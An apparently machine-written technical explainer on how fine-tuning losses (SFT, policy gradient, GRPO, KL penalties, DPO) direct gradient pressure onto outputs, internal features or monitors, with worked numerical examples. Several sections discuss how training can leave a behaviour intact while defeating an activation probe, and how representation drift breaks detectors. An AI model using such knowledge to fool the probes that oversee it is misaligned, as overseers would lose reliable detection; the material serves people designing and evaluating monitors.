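# How the mathematical form of a training loss decides where optimization pressure lands

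## What does it mean for a training loss to press on outputs, features or a monitor?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant, improve its mathematics or code, and stop it from producing unwanted text. Every fine-tuning method lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output on some examples falls short of what the developers want.

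The common losses belong to a few families. An imitation loss (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) raises the probability of given target responses. A contrastive preference loss, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the main example, acts on the difference between a preferred and a rejected response. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) samples the model's own responses and makes them more or less likely according to a reward. Many recipes also penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

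Two models fine-tuned with different losses can get similar scores on a behavioural test and still differ internally. For many uses this difference doesn't matter, but it does to a team that wants a dangerous ability removed, not just suppressed. It also matters to a team that monitors a model's internal activity with a detector and needs the detector to keep working after the next round of training. How far the choice of loss determines these outcomes is an open research question.

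### From a prompt to a response

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

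The model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to a running total that starts as the embedding. Interpretability researchers call this total the *residual stream*, and *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* draws it as a line from the embedding step to the output step. The value of the total at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the hidden states that corresponds to something the model represents, such as the text being in French or the reply being an insult.

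The last step turns the final hidden state $h$ into probabilities. The model multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, the output head, which has one row $w_v$ (an *output embedding*) for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, the *logit* $z_v = w_v \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The small model in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its output head has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. It uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, which *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes as the more common arrangement.

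A whole response has a probability too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy, so losses use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

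### How a loss on words changes every layer

Lowering a loss requires computing its slope for each of the model's weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*, and *backpropagation* computes it by working backwards from the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way against its slope and repeats the process on the next batch of examples.

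The simplest case is a loss equal to minus the log-probability of one target token. If the target after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. The slope with respect to the logits has a very simple form, which *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives in a few lines:

$$\nabla_z = p - y$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The slopes in the example are therefore −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for the other three tokens. A gradient descent step raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three, with the largest decrease for the most probable of the three.

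The chain rule then carries the correction one step further back, to the hidden state $h$, where it becomes $W^\top(p-y)$. The step moves $h$ towards the output embedding of "all" and away from a weighted mixture of the other output embeddings. Because $h$ is the sum of what all the layers below contributed, training can only change it by changing the weights that produce it. Backpropagation therefore continues down through every layer to the embeddings and works out each weight's share of the correction, so a loss that depends only on words still alters the whole network.

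The correction $p-y$ has as many entries as the vocabulary, but the head has to pass it back to the layers as a gradient on the hidden state, which has far fewer. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured the effect in five families of pretrained models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Between 95 and 99% of the gradient's norm was lost at this step, and the remainder pointed only loosely in the original direction, with a cosine similarity mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The head's own update uses every entry of the correction, since the gradient for its row $w_v$ is $(p_v - y_v)\,h$, as *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) shows. Godey and Artzi's measurements used ordinary web text, so the percentages may differ in fine-tuning, but the gradient of any loss on the logits has to pass through the same matrix.

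Many different internal arrangements of a model produce the same text. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. If you multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the output doesn't change, so a loss computed from the text alone has the same value for both networks. Which arrangement training reaches depends on the starting weights, the examples, and the route the gradient takes. The form of the loss affects the result through that route. *Optimization pressure* on part of a model is the direction and size of the change that gradient descent on a given loss makes there.

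### Three places where the pressure can land

Suppose a model sometimes writes toxic replies, and its developers fine-tune it to stop. Before this fine-tuning, the hidden states that lead to toxic replies differ from the rest along some direction, the toxicity feature, which a detector reads.

Training may erase the feature, so that the hidden states no longer carry the distinction. It may instead leave the feature intact but make later layers stop acting on it, or make the model seldom enter the states where it is active. The replies are non-toxic in both cases, but in the second the feature is still there, and an unusual prompt or a little further training might bring the old behaviour back. Worse, training may lower only the detector's score and leave the replies as toxic as before.

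So pressure can land on the outputs, on the features that produce them, or on a monitor's score. A *monitor* is anything that uses a model's outputs, written reasoning or activations to detect a behaviour. Its score can fall because the loss contains that score and gradient descent lowers it directly. It can also fall by accident, when training for an unrelated purpose changes the features the monitor relies on. Researchers call this change *representation drift*, whether or not the behaviour changes too.

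A lower rate of toxic replies cannot distinguish between these outcomes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, count five explanations for the same fall in an unwanted behaviour. Training may have removed the mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation that supports it, steered the model away from the states in which it is active, or weakened the path from those states to the output. Their own cases are repetition and sycophancy, but their local model of a behaviour works for toxicity too:

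$$P(\text{behaviour}) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top (z + \tau)\big), \qquad z = U^\top \phi$$

The vector $\phi$ is the model's standardized internal state. $U$ holds the few directions that matter for the behaviour, and $z$ is the state's position along them. $\beta$ is how strongly the output depends on that position, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training can rotate $U$, shift $z$, or change $\beta$ and $\tau$.

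A numerical example with a single direction shows the ambiguity. Let $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = -1$, and suppose a provocative prompt puts the model at $z = 3$. The chance of a toxic reply is $\sigma(4)$, or 98%. If training shifts the state to $z = 0$, the chance drops to $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%. If training instead leaves the state at $z = 3$ and moves the threshold to $\tau = -4$, the chance is also 12%. An evaluator who counts toxic replies gets the same result for both models, but a detector that reads $z$ fires only on the second.

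### Whose responses, and how far from the start

Responses that the model in training has just produced are *on-policy* data, and responses from anywhere else (a human writer, a stronger model, an old checkpoint) are *off-policy*. Under an imitation loss, the slope on a target token's own logit is $p-y$, which is −0.1 if the token already has probability 0.9 and −0.999 if it has probability 0.001. A model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it gives a high probability, while another author's text may contain many low-probability tokens. Comparing supervised fine-tuning on someone else's solutions with reinforcement learning on the model's own therefore changes the data as well as the loss.

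To say how far a model has moved, one needs a fixed point. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually from just before fine-tuning. The standard measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt allows only two replies, one toxic and one polite. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the fine-tuned policy gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.2) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.8), which is −0.046 + 0.199, or about 0.15. Swapping the two models gives about 0.30, so KL, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on which model comes first. If the policy never gave the toxic reply, the divergence would be only 0.22 in the order of the formula above, but infinite in the other order.

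Real prompts allow too many responses to list, so researchers draw samples from the policy and average the log-ratio over them. This average can hide a large change on a few prompts. If the change from 0.2 to 0.02 occurs on one prompt in a hundred and nothing else changes, the mean KL is 0.0015, which most people would read as "no change". KL on outputs also doesn't measure changes inside the network. Kornblith's pair of networks, with $A$ in one layer and $A^{-1}$ in the next, has a KL of exactly zero even though the two differ internally.

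### Probes: is the information still there?

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect a property. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the hidden state $h$ and flags a text when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

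AUC depends only on how the probe ranks texts, so it can stay perfect even when the probe no longer catches anything at its threshold. Say three toxic texts score 1, 2 and 3, three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers all six scores by 4, every toxic text still outranks every harmless one and the AUC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a frozen probe that failed in much this way, with the two classes still separable. Reports of a monitor's AUC should therefore also include its detection rate at a fixed threshold.

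Interpreting a probe's score requires knowing when the probe was fitted and whether its score was used to train the model. An *original* probe is fitted before fine-tuning and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A *retrained* probe is a new classifier fitted to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. A *held-out* probe is one whose score was not used in training. It is important when another probe's score was used, because the model may have learned a change that defeats that probe while others still work.

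If the original probe fails and a retrained one succeeds, the feature has moved. If the retrained probe also fails, the information is probably gone, at least in any form a linear classifier can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports both outcomes. In one, freshly retrained probes lost accuracy along with the old ones. In the other, continued training had spoiled the old probes, but a single affine map (a linear map plus a shift), fitted on pairs of activations without labels, restored them in all nine cases. Rotation made up only about half of the drift. Accounting for the rest required a non-rigid change in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, so "the feature rotated" is often too simple a description. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, realignment recovered much of the accuracy on an earlier task but not all of it.

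Even a retrained probe can miss information, because the researcher has to choose where to look. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe at the input and after every layer, reads each at the first token position where the information could exist, and reports the best accuracy. This is a sensible precaution against looking in the wrong layer, but it can still miss information stored in a non-linear form. The best of many noisy accuracies also tends to be slightly above chance even when there is nothing to find.

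Probes also err in the other direction. With enough examples, a classifier can learn the task on its own from hidden states that do not represent the answer in any interesting sense. A common check is to fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels and see how well it does. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

### Similarity scores: has the geometry changed?

Probes need labels and a property to look for. A cruder question is how much the hidden states have changed overall. The obvious tool is cosine similarity between the old and new hidden state for the same token, but a harmless rotation of the whole space is enough to ruin it. The most popular alternative is *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states of two models for the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, with the mean of each column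 subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is the same as the overlap between two tables of similarities, one per model, each recording how alike every pair of inputs looks. CKA is 1 when the two tables agree up to an overall scale.

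Rotating the feature space or rescaling it evenly does not change CKA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both CKA and cosine similarity because CKA would stay near 1 under a pure rotation, however far the cosine fell. This invariance is a drawback for someone who runs a monitor, since a probe trained before the rotation can end up pointing in entirely the wrong direction while CKA stays at 1.

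CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this on the language model BERT by deleting principal components (directions ordered by how much the states vary along them), starting with the smallest. At the last layer, CKA showed no detectable difference until 97% of the components were gone, when a probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The problem is probably worse in some newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and in models with such outliers one or two components can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. A toxicity feature in the other components could vanish with hardly any effect on CKA.

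It is just as easy to produce the opposite failure, where CKA is low but the networks behave almost identically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of the data far enough in one direction lowers CKA, even if the next layer ignores that direction. The limiting value contains the factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, moved or unmoved. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 0.0001. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained some language models to have low CKA with one another and found that their predictions had barely changed.

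A CKA value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers computed it. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) first averages the hidden states over all tokens of a text, which can hide a change confined to a few positions. Its CKA stayed above 0.998 across a reinforcement learning stage that raised one model's pass rate on mathematics problems from 43% to 65%. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares individual tokens instead. It also distinguishes CKA from another popular method, which passes a middle layer's hidden states through the output head to see what the model would predict from them. That method shows how much of the answer is already readable at a given layer, which can stay the same even when the geometry of the hidden states changes.

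*Principal angles* are more selective. Researchers pick the few directions that matter for one behaviour in each model and ask how far the two subspaces have turned relative to each other. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, each with $k$ dimensions, the angles are

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i(U_a^\top U_b)$$

where $\sigma_i$ denotes the $i$-th singular value. The average of $\cos^2\theta_i$ gives an overlap between 0 and 1. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0° and 90° and an overlap of 0.5. Random subspaces overlap by about $k/d$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, which for 8 directions out of 4,096 is 0.002, so even a modest overlap is far from accidental.

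Principal angles are useful only if the directions are well chosen. If a researcher keeps the top few principal components and two of them have nearly equal variance, a trivial change can push one out of the selection and make the subspace appear to rotate. A direction with high variance may have little to do with the behaviour, which is why Wang and colleagues check theirs against directions from a classifier. The angles also describe only $U$ in Wang and colleagues' formula, so in the numerical case above, where training shifted $z$ or moved $\tau$, the overlap would stay at 1.

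### Dictionaries: which features changed?

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognize, so researchers can see which ones became stronger or weaker during fine-tuning.

SAEs can give very different answers from cruder tools. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between raw hidden states before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96, while the similarity between the dictionary activations computed from those states fell as low as 0.557. The raw cosine may have missed a real reorganization, since a few large shared components can dominate it. Or the dictionary, which came from the old model, may encode slightly shifted states badly, since a small change can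 switch an entry near its activation threshold on or off. Comparing the cosines cannot settle which explanation is right. An SAE also leaves part of every hidden state unexplained, and changes in that part do not show up in the dictionary activations.

A *crosscoder* avoids the problem of the old dictionary by learning one dictionary for several models at once. In the version that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use, the encoder combines the activations $a^{(i)}$ of all the models into a single list of feature strengths,

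$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)}(x) + b\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from the feature activations $f$. The relative sizes of a feature's two decoder vectors show which model has the feature. If the fine-tuned model's vector accounts for half of the combined size of the two vectors, both models have the feature. A fraction near 1 means that fine-tuning introduced it, and a fraction near 0 means that only the base model has it.

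Two crosscoders trained separately are not comparable, because feature 2026 in one has no particular relation to feature 2026 in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore train a three-way crosscoder on the base model, an SFT model and an RL model together. The training objective creates another weakness because it penalizes the size of every decoder vector. If one model uses a feature only weakly, shrinking that model's decoder vector for the feature to zero may give a lower loss than representing it. The feature will then look exclusive to the other model, even though both use it.

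### Causal tests: does the model use it?

The evidence so far is correlational. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) rightly treats the layer where a CKA curve dips most as only a candidate for the place where the behaviour changed. To test whether a feature has any effect, researchers alter it while the model runs. If $v$ is a unit vector along the feature, *ablation* removes it from the hidden state, $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, and *steering* adds more of it, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Shi and colleagues do both, disabling a set of features in the RL model and amplifying the same set in the base model.

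Combined with probes, steering can separate the outcomes of the toxicity case, which a count of toxic replies cannot always do:

| What training did | Toxic replies | Original probe | Retrained probe | Steering along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the feature | Stop | Fails | Fails | Usually little effect |
| Kept the feature and routed around it | Stop | Works | Works | Toxicity returns, perhaps only at higher strength |
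| Kept the behaviour and evaded the detector | Continue | Fails | Works | Depends on whether the feature turned or only shifted |

The last column is the least reliable. Training can remove the toxicity signal from the hidden states but leave the later layers that responded to it intact. Steering then brings back behaviour that the model could no longer produce on its own. A large $\alpha$ can also push the hidden state to values it never takes in normal use, where strange output isn't evidence about the feature. Comparing the result with that of steering along a random direction of the same length helps catch this second problem.

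Ablation can fail to show that a behaviour depends on a feature, because networks often have more than one route to the same output, and another route may take over when the feature is removed. If the behaviour does disappear, the researcher still has to check that the model can write ordinary text, because general damage to the model would also remove the behaviour.

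## How does each loss turn an example into a change in the model?

The formulas for fine-tuning losses look quite different on paper, but their gradients share one form. A training step takes some responses, finds for each the change in the weights that would make it more probable, multiplies that change by a number, and adds up the results:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i c_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

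$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends only on the model, the prompt and the response, so it is the same under every loss. Losses differ in which responses $y_i$ they use and in the weight $c_i$ they give each one. A positive weight makes the response more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes SFT, DPO and several reinforcement learning methods in this way and calls $c_i$ the gradient coefficient.

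One small example will do for all of them. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its developers want C. The slope of a loss $-\log p_v$ with respect to the logits was $p-y$, and gradient descent moves the logits the opposite way, by an amount proportional to $y-p$. Call this the push on the logits. In the order (A, B, C), the pushes that raise each response are:

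- for A, (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1)
- for B, (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1)
- for C, (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9)

Every loss below is a weighted mixture of these three vectors.

### SFT and the plain policy gradient

SFT takes its responses from a data set and gives each a weight of 1. If the data set contains C, the push is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9).

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses with a reward function $r$ and raises the expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

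$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from a few samples, with $c_i$ equal to the reward. This method is called REINFORCE. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it for long responses and for agents that act in an environment. The environment's replies drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights, which leaves a sum over the log-probabilities of the model's own tokens.

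Let the reward be 1 for C and 0 for A and B. Nine samples in ten then contribute nothing, and the tenth contributes the full SFT push, so the average push is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09).

That is SFT's push multiplied by 0.1, the model's present probability of C. The factor appears because the expected reward with this reward function is $p_C$, so the policy gradient is the gradient of $p_C$, while SFT follows the gradient of $\log p_C$. The gradient of $\log p_C$ is the gradient of $p_C$ divided by $p_C$. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to describe SFT as a policy gradient in which producing the target gives a reward of $1/\pi(y \mid x)$. In the example, the reward for C would be 10, and the reward for a target with a probability of 0.001 would be 1,000. The survey also describes DFT, a method that multiplies each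 token's SFT loss by the model's probability for that token. For a one-token response, this makes SFT's push equal to the policy gradient's.

The line between the two families is therefore thinner than their names suggest. In rejection sampling, developers let the model answer, keep the correct answers and fine-tune on those with the ordinary SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* lists this method with a weight of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If the samples come fresh from the current model, the expected push is exactly REINFORCE's. (If the code averages over the kept responses only, the factor of 0.1 disappears and the push on this prompt is SFT's again.)

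Most implementations subtract a *baseline* $b$, usually an estimate of the average reward on the prompt, from the reward to get the *advantage*, $r-b$. The baseline changes individual steps but not the expected push, because $\sum_y \pi\, \nabla\log\pi = \nabla \sum_y \pi$, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to one. With $b = 0.1$, a sample of A has an advantage of −0.1 and produces a push of (−0.04, +0.03, +0.01). This step raises B, which is also wrong, three times as much as C, and only the average over many samples moves probability to the correct answer.

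### GRPO: grading on a curve

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$, and the loss averages over the tokens. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the verifiable reward $r_i$ as 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise.

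If a group of ten contains six As, three Bs and one C, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so C gets an advantage of +3 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. The average push on A, B and C is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3), which is the plain policy gradient divided by 0.3. A very large group gives the same result.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when prompts differ in difficulty. The push on C's logit is $1-p_C$ under SFT, $p_C(1-p_C)$ under the plain policy gradient and $\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)}$ under GRPO with a large group:

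| Probability of C | SFT | Plain policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

In a mixed batch, SFT's update comes mostly from prompts whose target has low probability under the model. The plain policy gradient's update comes mostly from prompts the model gets right about half the time, and almost none of it comes from the hardest prompts. GRPO is in between. Lambert notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to prompts with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for this reason, but those prompts include hard ones where a rare success is worth learning from.

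A small group of samples may not contain C. If C has a probability of 0.1, a group of eight will miss it 43% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no push. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, which is plenty for a probability of 0.1, but at 0.001 a group of 64 would still miss C 94% of the time. SFT avoids this problem because it trains on a response it is given, not one the model has to sample.

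GRPO samples its responses from a slightly older copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and may take several gradient steps before it samples again. To keep those steps small it uses a device called *clipping*, taken from an earlier algorithm, PPO. With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the objective for a token is

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

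The gradient of GRPO's clipped objective is $\rho \hat A\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta$ until the token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, then zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the push towards C stops once its probability rises above 0.12, and the push away from A stops once its probability falls below 0.48. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes GRPO as reweighted SFT with a gate.

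Clipping never blocks the gradient on the first step after sampling, because $\rho$ is then 1. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per round of sampling, so clipping had no effect in its run. When clipping does take effect, it limits each token's probability change in proportion to its starting probability, so rare tokens can gain very little. A token with probability 0.001 can only rise to about 0.0012 before the next round. Lambert describes a variant, CISPO, that caps $\rho$ as a multiplier and lets every token keep some gradient.

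### Reward with a KL penalty

None of the weights so far depends on the reference model. The usual way to bring it in is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Let $\delta(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is positive if the model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Both terms then fit into one sum over responses:

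$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\delta(y)\big]$$

Now define a new distribution by tilting the reference model towards high reward, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the sum into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

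Let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference model be the starting model. Only C has a nonzero reward, so its weight grows from 0.1 to $0.1e = 0.272$, while A and B keep 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by the total, 1.172, gives probabilities of 0.51 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.23 for C. A is still twice as probable as B because the tilt multiplies responses of equal reward by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor on C is $e^{10}$ and its probability rises to 0.9996, but A and B still split the rest two to one.

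The gradient of the penalized objective has the familiar form, with a weight of

$$c = r(x,y) - \beta\,\delta(y)$$

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for every response and the penalty has no effect. The first step is therefore the same as without a penalty, (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). It lowers A's logit more than B's, which begins to reduce the two-to-one ratio between them. As the model moves away from the reference, the penalty grows and counteracts this change. At the optimum for $\beta = 1$, the net weight is 0.16 for all three responses. Each weight then equals the average, so the gradient is zero and training stops.

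GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss instead of the reward, and in a different form. Both *DeepSeekMath* and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derive a contribution to the weight of

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

This weight is also zero at the start, but for a token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, it is $9\beta$, against $2.3\beta$ for the log-ratio. Averaged over the model's own samples, it gives $\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}} \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is an SFT gradient on the reference model's responses. The update therefore lowers the KL divergence taken in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which changes where training ends. With the plain reward and $\beta = 1$, the example would settle at about 0.46, 0.23 and 0.32. A and B keep their ratio, but C gets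 more. A stated value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of the penalty the code uses.

Lambert notes that many recipes for training on verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out. SFT never had one. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, show that the reference model enters the SFT objective only as a constant, which vanishes from the gradient. They tried to compensate by lowering the SFT learning rate, and in the best case the model's win rate after a later round of DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. Smaller steps can help for many reasons, so the gain is only weak support for their explanation.

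### DPO: a reward model in disguise

DPO aims at the same KL-regularized optimum without sampling responses or training a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses in which someone has judged one better than the other. In the original recipe, both responses come from the model before DPO, but developers often use text from other models. Lambert's examples are Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for which the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

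The derivation runs the closed-form solution backwards. Let $\delta^*(y)$ be the log-ratio between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\delta^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, since it is a sum over every possible response. But suppose that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Only the difference between two rewards matters then, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model in place of $\pi^*$ and taking minus the log-probability of the observed choice gives the DPO loss:

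$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big]$$

The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference probabilities are constants, so they drop out of $\nabla m$, and the chain rule gives the descent direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

In the common form, the preferred response is weighted by $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the rejected one by $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) lists these weights as advantages, alongside those of SFT and GRPO. At the start of training, $m$ is zero, so $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. It falls to 0.12 when $m$ reaches 2, and approaches 1 as the model moves a pair further in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that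 the model could degenerate without this factor.

Let C be the preferred response and B the rejected one. Subtracting B's push from C's removes the probabilities altogether:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(-0.6, -0.3, +0.9) - (-0.6, +0.7, -0.1)\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(0, -1, +1)$$

The loss doesn't push on A's logit, although A is the model's most frequent answer, but A's probability still changes. If a small step moves the logits by $\eta\,(0,-1,+1)$, B's probability falls by about $0.24\eta$ and those of A and C rise by about $0.12\eta$ each, so half of the probability B loses goes to A, which isn't in the pair.

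The original experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, so the first push was only a twentieth of (0, −1, +1). This doesn't imply that DPO changes a model less than SFT does, because Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The direction of the push and the relative weights of different examples remain.

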